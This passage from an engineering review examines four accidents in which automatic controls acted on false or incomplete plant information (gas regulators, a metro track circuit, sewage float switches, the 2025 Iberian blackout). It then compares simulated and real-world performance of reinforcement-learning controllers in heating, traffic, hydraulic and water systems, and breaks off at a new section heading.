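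## What happened when automatic controls acted on false information about old equipment?

In four accidents between 2009 and 2025, automatic equipment responded to false or incomplete information about the plant. The equipment included gas regulators, a train-protection system, float switches, and the standard controls and protection of a power grid. All of these followed fixed logic rather than learned behavior, which made the accidents easier to reconstruct because investigators could work out what each device had responded to and compare it with the real state of the plant.

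### Merrimack Valley, 2018: regulators connected to a dead main

On 13 September 2018, a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, finished connecting a new plastic gas main and cut off the cast-iron main it replaced. Within minutes, houses in Lawrence and two neighbouring towns caught fire, and several exploded. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

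The network dated from the early 1900s and ran at low pressure. Its mains carried gas at about the pressure household appliances use, and houses had no regulators of their own. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the gas from about 75 psi to about half a psi, each with two regulators in series. One held the pressure at its setpoint, and the other would take over if the first failed. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the setpoints were 11 and 14 inches of water (about 0.4 and 0.5 psi), according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Incident Report* (2022).

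The regulators measured pressure through sensing lines, small pipes that ran to the main downstream. At Winthrop Avenue both lines still ran to the cast-iron main. When the crew isolated that main, its pressure fell and the regulators opened to raise it. The extra gas went into the live network instead, so the reading kept falling and both regulators opened fully. The hill zone's mislabelled sensor had the same effect on its pump.

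The zero-pressure reading that the state report calls "false" was an accurate reading of the wrong pipe, so a test of the instruments would have found no fault. Investigators tested the regulators afterwards and found that they worked as designed.

The arrangement had caused no trouble for more than a year. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts had connected the new main to the network before a long delay in the project. While gas could flow between the two mains, a sensing line on either one gave the right pressure. Crews had already made 12 connections on the project from the same kind of instructions. The work on 13 September was the first to abandon the old main, which exposed the hidden failure.

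Poor records help explain why the plans did not mention the sensing lines. The engineer who wrote them relied mainly on the company's digital map, which did not show sensing lines, and the station drawings did not show them either. The information existed on paper, in valve books, old maps, as-built sketches and books that technicians kept in their vehicles. A supervisor told NTSB investigators that staff called the old books "our bibles". Employees were not supposed to keep them, because they might be out of date, but he had sometimes found them more current than the new drawings.

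Several people also knew that someone had to move the lines. In October 2016, a construction leader emailed the department that maintained the regulators to say that the crew would be "eventually moving the static lines" (another name for sensing lines). The recipient had left the company by the time of the accident. A contract inspector recalled agreeing with the same construction leader to discuss the move once the project was further along. Nobody wrote a work order. The project passed two formal reviews, but the regulator department's signature on the review form was optional, and nobody there signed.

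Columbia Gas had described this type of accident in a 2015 notice, which warned that a regulator would open, with possibly catastrophic results, if its sensing line broke or if someone isolated the line from the regulator. But the precautions in the notice applied to digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew was working more than 2,000 feet away. The company had treated the danger as pipe damage, although a valve half a mile away could cause the same loss of signal.

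A monitoring centre in Columbus, Ohio, had correct pressure readings. It recorded a sudden rise at 3:57 p.m. and received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04. The centre could monitor the network but not operate it, so the controller phoned a technician at 4:06. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard the rush of gas and shut down the regulators. At 5:19 a gauge at a nearby house still read 2.5 psi, more than five times the normal pressure.

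The second regulator was a backup in case the first one broke, but both relied on the same measurement, so the backup gave no protection when that measurement was wrong. Engineers call this a common mode failure. The station still met federal rules, which required that no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", should disable both the regulator and its backup. The NTSB had investigated a nearly identical but non-fatal accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977, when a gas company isolated a cast-iron main with the sensing lines still attached and overpressurised more than 750 customers' lines.

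The network had no device to limit its pressure independently of the regulators. The NTSB suggests relief valves, temporary slam-shut valves (which close when the pressure goes too high) or workers at critical points who could close valves by hand. The company later added slam-shut valves to its low-pressure stations. Such a valve has to measure pressure in the live network, because one that measured it in the dead main would have stayed open on 13 September.

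Columbia Gas's parent company then located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs. Other doubts about the condition of the network remained after the explosions. On the evening of the accident, the company reported that it had closed the valves supplying the area, but a reading at 10:18 p.m. showed that gas was still getting in. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities traces most of that gas to a partly open valve. The company later checked 4,892 service lines in the area it had rebuilt and found that about 921 needed further work because crews had not abandoned them properly.

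### Fort Totten, 2009: an occupied track that read as vacant

Railways commonly detect trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and the signal no longer reaches the receiver, so the control system treats a missing signal as a train. This design is fail-safe because a broken wire or a dead power supply also removes the signal, and the system responds by stopping traffic.

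On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that the modules of one track circuit had begun to oscillate electrically on their own. The circuit's fail-safe design covered the loss of a signal, but the oscillation produced a spurious signal that resembled the real one. The circuit therefore showed clear track while a train stood on it.

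The same fault also stopped train 214, which the system could not detect. Metro's control system sends each train speed commands, and train 214 halted when it lost them. Its operator assumed he was too close to the train ahead, which was standing at the Fort Totten platform, and expected to move again shortly. He had no reason to suspect a fault, since he had already slowed several times behind that train.

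Train 112 was following in automatic mode. According to recorded data, its speed command dropped from 55 mph to zero at 4:56:41 p.m., as it should have with a train ahead, but returned to 55 mph after 39 seconds. The collision cut power to the live rail 48 seconds later. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in the cab of train 112, whose operator was among the dead.

Metro had already seen this kind of failure in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains, leading to two near-collisions. Metro's engineers devised a more thorough test for track circuits and issued bulletins requiring its use, but none of the technicians NTSB investigators interviewed after the 2009 collision had heard of the test. When the investigators tested the Rosslyn modules that year, they found the same kind of oscillation. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn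 circuit had been malfunctioning since at least 1988, when the records begin.

Recent maintenance should have exposed the fault. Metro was gradually replacing its original General Railway Signal equipment with components from Union Switch & Signal. Near Fort Totten, this work included replacing impedance bonds, the trackside units that connect a track circuit to the rails. Metro used the new manufacturer's bonds with the old manufacturer's modules. The NTSB examined this mixing of parts, but it listed the failed modules and the neglected test in its statement of probable cause. It concluded that if the crews had used the enhanced test after their work, they would have discovered that the circuit was failing to detect trains.

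The controllers' alarms were a weak safeguard. Metro used the term "always-reporting block" for a fault that shows a train where there is none, which delays traffic, and "non-reporting block" for one that shows clear track under a train, which can kill people. A sample of the controllers' display shows two always-reporting blocks between Fort Totten and the previous station. Managers gave malfunctions in the train control system a low priority, which the NTSB thinks probably affected how technicians, controllers and train operators responded to them.

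The line needed a second way to locate trains. A train cannot leave the railway between one track circuit and the next, so a program that followed each train along the line could have treated a train's disappearance as a fault and held the train behind it. Without such a check, the last safeguard was the operator's view of the track. The manufacturer had also not supplied a maintenance plan that would detect spurious signals as the modules aged. The NTSB addressed recommendations to six other US transit systems that used the modules.

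### West Point, 2017: float switches that could not rise

Seattle's West Point plant treats a mixture of sewage and storm water, and at high tide it relies on four pumps to push the treated water into Puget Sound. At 2:12 a.m. on 9 February 2017, during a storm, an electrical failure cut power to two of them. The other two stopped about two minutes later because of heavy vibration. Kelly (2017), in *West Point Flood Investigation Findings Report*, adds that the discharge valves had lost power and could not open, so operators could not restart the remaining pumps despite repeated attempts.

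The first automatic safeguard worked. A float switch detected high water in the final pumping station, and gates closed to stop water flowing in from the primary tanks, where solids settle out. But pumps were still sending raw sewage into those tanks. A second set of float switches should have stopped these pumps when the water rose to a foot below the overflow level. All eight float-switch circuits failed, and the tanks overflowed at 2:25, ten minutes after the gates had closed. The flooding lasted 40 minutes, until operators stopped the pumps by hand.

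Each float was a steel ball, 4½ inches across, on a rod inside a 6-inch pipe. Kelly found rods so bent that the ball would have pressed against the pipe wall, apparently keeping it from rising freely. A jammed float gives the same output as a float in a half-empty tank, so the pumps' safety circuit could not detect the jam. The wiring was sound, so fail-safe wiring like that of a track circuit would not have helped.

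The floats did not start the emergency, and even working floats could not have prevented all the pollution. When the raw-sewage pumps stop, the incoming water rises and opens a gate that sends it into the Sound untreated. But working floats should have kept the plant from flooding, which was a much larger loss. The King County Auditor's Office (2019) puts the discharge of untreated or partly treated sewage at 244 million gallons and the damage at $23 million. Over the next 77 days, nearly 8 billion gallons received only limited treatment because the plant was not working properly.

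The switches should have been independent of the earlier failures, because they acted through hard-wired relays instead of the plant's control computers and had battery power. But they shared the same design and cleaning routine. Kelly told a public hearing that they had been "maintained to a fault". *A disaster years in the making* (Willmsen and Mapes, 2017) reports that staff laid the switches on concrete to hose them down, and that the weight of the ball bent the rods.

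In 2004 a consultant recommended regular mechanical tests of the float switches, which would have shown whether the balls moved. The first test caused minor flooding, and after that employees tested only the circuits. Those tests could confirm that a raised float would stop the pumps, but not that the water could lift it. In 2006 the switches gave no warning of another flood because someone had left them in bypass mode after an electrical test. Two years later an employee noted on a work order that it was "questionable that they would work correctly in a plant emergency". Staff repaired the floats and put them back.

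As in Massachusetts, correct readings were available. Another type of level sensor, called a bubbler, set off alarms at 2:21 a.m., four minutes before the two tanks overflowed, but the supervisor did not see these alarms. King County's *Independent Assessment of the West Point Treatment Plant* (2017) counts 2,315 alarms in 51 minutes, or about 45 a minute, and the control system did not rank them by importance. The supervisor said each one stayed on the screen for only seconds.

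A link from the bubblers to the pumps would have stopped the flow without anyone having to read an alarm. The assessment also recommends more passive systems, which would relieve high water even when power or automation fails. It concludes that the operators did everything that could reasonably be expected of them. The state regulator blamed the plant's owner. The Washington Department of Ecology's *West Point treatment plant fined and required to make significant investments* (2017) announced a $361,000 fine and cited poor operation, inadequate maintenance, and a lack of backup equipment.

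### Spain and Portugal, 2025: voltage support that did not arrive

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, when the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind, a cascade in which rising voltage disconnected one group of generators after another.

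Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Transmission lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded.

Most renewable plants in Spain could not respond in this way, because Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. A solar plant with a ratio of 0.2 absorbs 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) at 100 MW, 10 at 50 MW, and none once it disconnects. The amount does not depend on voltage, and a plant that disconnects because the voltage is too high raises it further for the plants still connected.

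ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) also describes shortfalls in other kinds of support. Conventional generators were supposed to keep their reactive power in line with a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time, and some did not. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and a generator that fell short faced no economic penalty. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them manually. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

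| Time | Event | Seconds since first major loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada loses 355 MW of generation | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz loses 727 MW | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Five provinces, including Badajoz again, lose 928 MW | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |

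The three major losses totaled about 2,000 MW, a small trigger for a blackout that eventually took out more than 30,000 MW. They were enough to start the cascade because many Spanish plants were already near the voltage at which their protection would disconnect them. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and many protection settings differed from the official requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Bialek notes in *Iberian blackout* that one transformer disconnected, along with its generators, while the transmission voltage was still below the Spanish limit.

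The automatic defence plan then made matters worse. Falling frequency normally means that demand exceeds generation, so the plan disconnected customers. This also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and lightened the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The frequency reading was correct and the grid was short of generation, but the plan responded only to frequency, while the generators were disconnecting because of voltage.

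In the half-hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators reconnected lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors to damp the swings, but these measures also contributed to the high voltage. ENTSO-E judges that they damped the swings and that the voltage stayed within its permitted range.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from a US electricity research institute, is more critical. It estimates that damping was close to zero during the swings and argues that the operators treated the symptoms without removing the cause. It notes that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day recorded in 2025. EPRI did the review under contract to Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with generators in Spain, and relied on ENTSO-E's earlier factual report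 and the companies' own data. Who was at fault remains in dispute. According to Bialek, Spain's regulator opened investigations in April 2026 into both the grid operator and power companies.

This accident fits the pattern of false information about old equipment least well of the four. Many of the plants involved were new, and the main fault was a wrong expectation about how equipment would behave, not a bad sensor. The same was true of the inverter settings that NERC compared and the western American grid model of 1996. Bialek says that the causes of many disconnections remain unknown because operators could see so little of the small generators on local networks.

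The missing safeguard was fast, automatic voltage control. Portugal already required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and no Portuguese generators had disconnected by the time the Spanish cascade took hold. The panel recommends changes to how generators control voltage and a defence plan that can handle rapid voltage changes, all of which is possible with existing technology.

### What is known about failures of learned control

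These accidents don't show how often learned controllers fail. Accounts of learned controllers in service come mostly from their owners. K-water describes savings and State Grid Zhejiang describes a successful intervention, but neither reports the number of wrong commands, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Suspicion of AI can't replace that data, as the US ground stop of November 2026 showed.

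A failure of learned control could also be recorded as an equipment failure. Suppose a learned controller had been running West Point's raw-sewage pumps and had kept them at full speed because the floats showed no high water. Investigators would still have found bent rods and correctly named them as a cause, but they might never have asked whether a better-trained controller would have taken the bubbler readings into account.

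### Which lessons carry over?

A learned controller would be as vulnerable as a regulator to a reading from the wrong pipe. Suppose a utility had trained one on the Winthrop Avenue station's logs from 2017. In those logs, opening the regulators always raised the measured pressure, but the controller couldn't have learned from them, or from more data of the same kind, that this depended on a connection half a mile away.

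Software could have detected the problem as it happened, because the regulators were opening while the pressure reading fell. In the equation for the hill zone, this means the gain b had dropped to zero. Checking for that mismatch does not require machine learning, but the software would have had to act quickly. The Lawrence fire department received its first notification at 4:11 p.m., 14 minutes after the pressure began to rise.

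The accidents also show that two safeguards are independent only if they do not share anything that might fail. At Winthrop Avenue the two regulators shared a main, and at West Point the floats shared a cleaning routine. A learned controller and its monitor can share something less visible, such as a set of logs or an as-built record. Correct readings from separate instruments are a better safeguard if they can trigger action. The pressure sensors in Massachusetts and the bubblers at West Point could only raise alarms.

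These failures don't show that old infrastructure needs less automation. At West Point, people took about 40 minutes to stop pumps that a working switch would have stopped before the tanks overflowed, and in Spain no operator could have connected the remaining reactors within 20 seconds. Official investigations also concentrate on disasters, so they leave out the times when an automatic control received bad information and did no harm, or when a backup worked and nobody outside the plant heard about it.

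The hardest lesson to apply to AI controllers is how to predict such failures. The NTSB concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would have revealed the danger at Winthrop Avenue. In this analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. It would have worked there because anyone who understands a regulator knows what it does when its sensing line loses pressure, and the company had described this in a notice three years earlier. If the controller is a neural network, engineers can still list the failed sensor, but they cannot work out the controller's response from its design. They have to test the controller with the failed sensor's readings at many flows and pressures, and repeat the tests after each retraining.

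## How much worse do learned controllers do on real plants than in simulation?

Engineers usually test learned controllers in a simulator, so they need to know how closely simulated results match real ones. Most studies of RL for industrial plants test only in simulation. In the few that also test on real equipment, the gap between simulated and real performance varies widely. A learned controller for a factory heating network lost all of its advantage over a conventional one when it was used on the real plant, while a learned traffic signal in a German town seems to have kept most of its advantage.

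The simplest way to measure the gap is to subtract a controller's simulated result from its real one. But prices, weather and demand also differ between the two tests. A fairer measure uses a conventional controller as the reference in both places:

gap = (learned − conventional, on the real plant) − (learned − conventional, in simulation)

If the results are costs, a positive gap means that the learned controller lost ground on the real plant.

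### A factory heating network in Darmstadt

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed for this formula. The plant is the high-temperature heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes only heat. One tank stores heat for later use, and a second, the buffer, sits between the equipment that makes heat and the equipment that uses it. The network should supply water at 70°C during production and at 55°C when it only heats the building.

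The RL agent provides supervisory control, while local controllers still run the pumps and valves. Every three minutes, the agent picks one of three settings for each heat and power unit, the boiler and the storage tank, giving 81 (3⁴) possible combinations. Once a heat and power unit starts, the agent must keep it running for at least three hours. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves its permitted range (45 to 85°C during production), the factory's ordinary rule-based controller takes over until the temperature recovers. This is a fallback controller, a simpler controller that takes over when the learned one leaves set limits.

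The agent trained on simulated weeks in a physics-based model of the network, which the researchers had calibrated with real measurements. Its reward combined the cost of gas, electricity and maintenance with penalties for cold water and frequent starts. The table compares the agent with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and 3 real ones. A kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius.

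| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, RL | Real plant, rule-based | Real plant, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
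| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18 per cent and beat the rule-based controller on every measure except wear. On the real plant it cost about 4 per cent more and was better only on carbon dioxide. The network stayed stable, but the water was further below its target temperature.

By the formula above, the gap in cost is (8.6 − 8.3) − (7.2 − 8.8) = 1.9 cents per kWh, which is more than the whole simulated saving of 1.6 cents. Subtracting RL's simulated cost from its real cost would give only 1.4 cents, because it leaves out the 0.5 cents by which the rule-based controller was cheaper on the real plant than in simulation. The same pattern is clearer in the efficiency figures, where RL hardly changed but the rule-based controller rose by 5 percentage points. Part of RL's simulated advantage may therefore have come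 from a simulator that understated the rule-based controller's performance.

Wear is an exception. In Lademann and colleagues' own figures, the average run lengthened from 4.4 hours to 10.8, although they list wear among the measures on which RL did worse in reality.

### What the calibration missed

Before the test, the simulator looked fairly accurate. Its totals over two days were within 6 per cent of measured electricity use and 5 per cent of measured gas use. An earlier version, described by Lademann, Clement and colleagues in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, had underestimated electricity use by 13.3 per cent and gas use by 11.6 per cent over 24 hours.

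But a simulator can get the energy total right and the water temperature wrong, because temperature depends on when the heat arrives. Suppose it overestimates the heat from the network by 10 kWh every morning and underestimates it by 10 kWh every afternoon. The daily total is correct, but at midday the real buffer is colder than the simulated one. The real RL result was worst on temperature.

Calibration adjusts uncertain parameters, such as the rate at which a tank loses heat, within ranges that engineers set beforehand. Several of the Darmstadt parameters stopped at the edge of their ranges, so values outside those ranges would probably have fit the data better. Lademann and colleagues take this as a sign of remaining model mismatch or measurement errors.

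For example, suppose a simulator leaves out a stretch of uninsulated pipe. The program may raise the tank's heat loss to its limit to make up the difference. The energy total then comes out nearly right, but the simulated tank cools faster than the real one. In the hill zone, extra pipe roughness hid the shut valve in the same way.

Errors in the storage tank's model would have mattered a great deal to this agent, because it used the tank constantly, both in simulation and on the real plant. It frequently switched between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. Each tank has only three temperature sensors, and the water inside forms layers, so nobody knows exactly how much heat it holds. Errors in the tank's model may explain some of the cold water, but Lademann and colleagues do not trace the shortfall to a particular error.

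They do explain why the agent failed to take advantage of changing electricity prices. It received no forecasts, and its reward and training gave too little weight to later savings. These design weaknesses were also present in simulation, so they cannot by themselves account for the gap.

### How much can three days show?

Three days don't cover a factory's weekly pattern of demand. With only one real result per controller, nobody can tell how much the results would vary across repeated tests.

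The researchers kept the production schedule, heat demand and other electricity use the same for both controllers but could not choose the starting temperatures. A tank that starts hot supplies heat that adds nothing to the cost measured during the test. Different starting temperatures could therefore account for some or all of the 0.3-cent difference in cost, but they are less likely to explain the colder water. If the shortfall is a simple average over time, the water would have to stay 20 K below target for more than eight hours after a cold start to add 2.4 K to the three-day figure.

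The RL figures also include any time when the rule-based fallback controller had taken over, and Lademann and colleagues do not report how often that happened. Without the fallback, the water might have been even colder.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is specific to RL. The project's data set, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, includes simulated and real runs of predictive control and of a market-based controller, in which pieces of equipment bid against each other. If the performance of those controllers dropped as much as RL's did between simulation and the real system, the simulator would be the more likely cause.

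The Darmstadt plant is also much better measured than most. Meters record the heat, electricity and gas of every unit, whereas a legacy plant might have one gas meter for the whole building. A simulator could match that meter's total while attributing to the boiler heat that came from another unit. Lademann and colleagues add that even at Darmstadt, manufacturers often don't provide details of how components behave. As the plant drifts, the owner may also have to recalibrate the simulator and retrain the agent repeatedly.

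A gap on a poorly recorded plant would also be harder to detect. The Darmstadt researchers could give both controllers the same heat demand, but a water utility cannot make a city repeat last week's water use. In the hill zone, service would drop in the top streets, which have no sensor. All this suggests that poor records would make the gap larger and easier to miss, but we cannot tell by how much from a single plant.

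### The same machine with a better and a worse model

Xu and Tran come closer to testing the effect of poor records, because they trained one controller on a simplified model of a pendulum and cart and another on a detailed model of the same system. They recorded five real runs with each. With the simplified model's controller, the pendulum fell within 5 seconds in one run, and the cart left its track after about 4 seconds in another and about half a minute in a third. In the other two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The detailed model's controller kept the pendulum up even after taps that tilted it by about 14 degrees.

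A broader simulated test showed the problem much more clearly than the earlier one, in which the cart only strayed slightly out of range. Xu and Tran tried about 81,000 combinations of starting position and speed on the detailed model. The controller trained on that model succeeded from 57 per cent of them, and the other controller from 20 per cent. They chose many of these starting points near ones that had already worked, so the percentages are useful only for comparing the two controllers.

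The simplified model left out friction on the cart, which probably contributed to the failure. The omission seemed reasonable because, with no controller running, changing the friction had relatively little effect on the motion. But under the controller trained without friction, it ranked fifth of 12 parameters for influence on the results, compared with ninth under the other controller. The importance of an error in the records therefore depends partly on the controller, so a utility can't work out which records to check first by studying the plant alone.

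A pendulum is a harsh test because it falls over if the controller does nothing, while a water network usually settles by itself. The hydraulic test bench in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (Maitan, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to industrial equipment. A valve controls the oil that drives a piston against a stiff spring, and an RL agent adjusts two gains in a conventional controller so that the force follows a target.

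The researchers replaced the textbook equations with a neural network trained on measurements from the bench. The network's error in predicting the piston's force was roughly 900 times smaller than that of the equations. They then compared three controllers on the real bench: one with fixed gains, one with an agent trained only in the neural-network simulator, and one with an agent trained in the simulator and then on the bench. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in newtons as the force rose and fell by 300 newtons.

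| Cycles per second | Fixed gains | Trained in simulation only | Also trained on the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.3 |

Although the simulator was accurate, the agent trained only in simulation did no better than fixed gains at the highest speed and worse at the others. Adding training on the bench cut the error by 12 to 14 per cent at the three higher speeds, though some of that improvement may simply reflect more training. Maitan and colleagues do not report the agents' errors in simulation, so the experiment does not measure the sim-to-real gap.

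The result may be weak because the simulator's data came from the bench while a stable controller was running it, so the agent may have tried movements that the data did not cover.

### Traffic signals, water networks and grids

The broadest test of learned traffic signals uses two simulators and no real junction. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO. They first adjusted the vehicles in both simulators so that the same controller produced similar travel times in each. Then they introduced one kind of mismatch at a time on ten networks modelled on places in the United States, Germany and China.

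Controllers did worse under every kind of mismatch. A delay between the controller's command and the lights changing did the most harm. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, so with a 60-second delay a controller makes six decisions before the first one takes effect. Performance generally fell most in congested networks. Among the sensor problems, shortening the stretch of road that sensors covered did more harm than disabling some sensors. A city could use this ranking to decide what to check first, but the size of the losses depends on the delays and faults that Al Rafi and colleagues chose to simulate.

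Other simulated tests use real data. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses measured traffic counts and the road layout of a junction in Kuwait. It does not compare the simulated queues with real ones, which would have required more detailed data and the traffic authority's approval.

A team at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, tested an RL agent in simulation and at a real junction in Lemgo, Germany. The team built a simulation of the junction using rush-hour traffic counts and trained the agent in it. Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* reports a 10 to 15 per cent improvement in traffic flow in simulation and warns that the agent would need adjusting for the real street. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, a presentation by the project's leader, reports that the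 agent cut travel times on the street by about 10 per cent on average.

That average comes from nine comparisons with the conventional signal control, each lasting one to several hours. The team chose periods with similar traffic and measured travel times with cameras at the junction. Queues can extend beyond the cameras' view, so the team also checked Google's vehicle data for 300 metres in each direction and found a reduction there too.

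The Lemgo result suggests a modest gap, but "traffic flow" and travel time are different measures, and the presentation gives no range for the nine comparisons. The team had also fitted new cameras and radar to the junction, so some of the gain may have come from better measurements if the conventional control was still using older, coarser sensors. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) reports that the project covered one junction instead of the planned ten because of the work needed to equip each one. The project's figures for lower emissions come only from simulation.

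Research on water networks includes more simulators than field tests. Salaorni and colleagues compare an RL pump controller with fixed rules, but they run both in the EPANET simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* treats an agent that performs well on a simulated benchmark network as a good candidate for real networks, an inference that failed in Darmstadt.

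*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) provides logs from a real system run by people and a simulator that hydraulic specialists have checked. A researcher can use the logs to test whether the simulator reproduces what happened under the operators' commands, but the logs don't show what would have happened under an RL agent's commands.

The power-grid projects described earlier do not measure the gap either. The East China voltage agent has detailed results only from the software used to train it, and the Xinchang agent's only reported result is from the real grid.

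### Where learned control has worked on real equipment

A learned controller has worked for months setting speed limits on a busy American motorway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 speed signs controlled by reinforcement learning along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The system started in March 2024 and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months.

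The agents trained in a simulator on a 7-mile stretch with eight signs. In simulated tests of the longer route, traffic moved better than under the conventional algorithm already in use. On the real road, the new system was 14 per cent better at correctly warning drivers of slow traffic ahead and responded to unexpected congestion with 75 per cent less delay. These results are strong, but the gap between simulated and real performance can't be calculated from them because the two sets of tests used different measures. The paper also reports 26 per cent fewer crashes per unit of traffic, but that figure reflects the introduction of the whole speed-limit system, not just the effect of learning.

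Several features of the project made success more likely. Each agent needed only nearby speeds and traffic density, which roadside radar supplied, and chose from just five speed limits. Fixed rules prevented sharp drops in the limit from one sign to the next and overrode the agents as little as 2 per cent of the time. Before the launch, the team ran the system in shadow mode, using live data without posting its speed limits, and corrected the problems it found. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also measured the mismatch between simulated and real traffic data and found that the agents tolerated it. Drivers provide some protection as well, since they can see the road and slow down whatever the sign shows.

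Learned controllers have also done well on real heating and cooling systems, sometimes without a simulator. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. The RL controller learned from the house's past data. It used 22 per cent less energy than the existing controller, while predictive control used 20 per cent less, but the RL controller left the occupants slightly less comfortable. Predictive control did better once the results were adjusted for comfort.

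Agents trained in simulators have saved energy in homes too. Mulayim and colleagues list two tests in a Swiss demonstration building. Savings against measured baselines were 27 per cent in the 5-day test and 26 to 32 per cent in the 30-day test. A five-day test in Tennessee cut costs by 11 to 21 per cent, but its baseline was simulated, so an error in the simulator could have inflated the saving.

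In one cited test on commercial heating and cooling, reinforcement learning cut energy use by 48 per cent and a form of data-driven predictive control cut it by more than 50 per cent. When the controllers failed, the cause was often a communication error rather than the control method.

Buildings hold heat, so one bad decision usually changes the temperature slowly, but their equipment can respond in ways that a general model would miss. The Tennessee agent switched between a high and a low thermostat setting. In the Indiana house, the same method would have turned on the heat pump's inefficient electric backup heater, so the agent there needed a different set of actions.

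These successful deployments measured the result well and limited what the agent could do. Neither is guaranteed on a legacy plant, where an instrument may be missing and a protective device may be untested. The table lists the main results. The percentages use different measures and baselines, so averaging them would not give a typical gap.

| Plant | Study | Training source | Simulated result | Real result |
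|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory heating network | Lademann and colleagues | Physical simulator calibrated with plant data | Cost 18% below rule-based control; water 0.9 K too cold, against 1.1 K | Cost 4% above rule-based control; water 3.5 K too cold, against 1.1 K |
| Pendulum on a cart | Xu and Tran | Simplified model | Balanced | Three failures and two shaky runs |
| Pendulum on a cart | Xu and Tran | Detailed model | Balanced | Balanced, even after taps |
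| Hydraulic actuator | Maitan and colleagues | Neural network fitted to bench data | Not reported | No better than fixed gains at the highest speed, worse at the others |
| Traffic signal, Lemgo | Müller; Fraunhofer | Traffic simulator with measured rush-hour counts | Traffic flow 10–15% better | Travel time about 10% shorter |
| Motorway speed limits, Nashville | Zhang and colleagues | Traffic simulator | Traffic moved better than under the earlier algorithm | Warnings 14% more accurate; 75% less delay in responding to congestion |
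| House heating and cooling, Indiana | Mulayim and colleagues | Past data from the house | No simulator | 22% less energy, slightly less comfort |
| Ten traffic-signal networks | Al Rafi and colleagues | CityFlow simulator | Worse under every mismatch in a second simulator | No real test |
| Town water network | Salaorni and colleagues | EPANET simulator | Compared with fixed rules in the same simulator | No real test |

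## Can the model be corrected, or the controller trained to tolerate its errors?

The most direct way to correct a wrong model is to measure the plant and change the model until the two agree, which engineers call system identification. The Darmstadt team did this before its tests, and its simulator still misled the RL agent. Utilities often have years of logs to fit a model to, but most come from a plant that a controller was already holding steady, and such logs can contain little information.

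### What the logs of a well-run plant leave out

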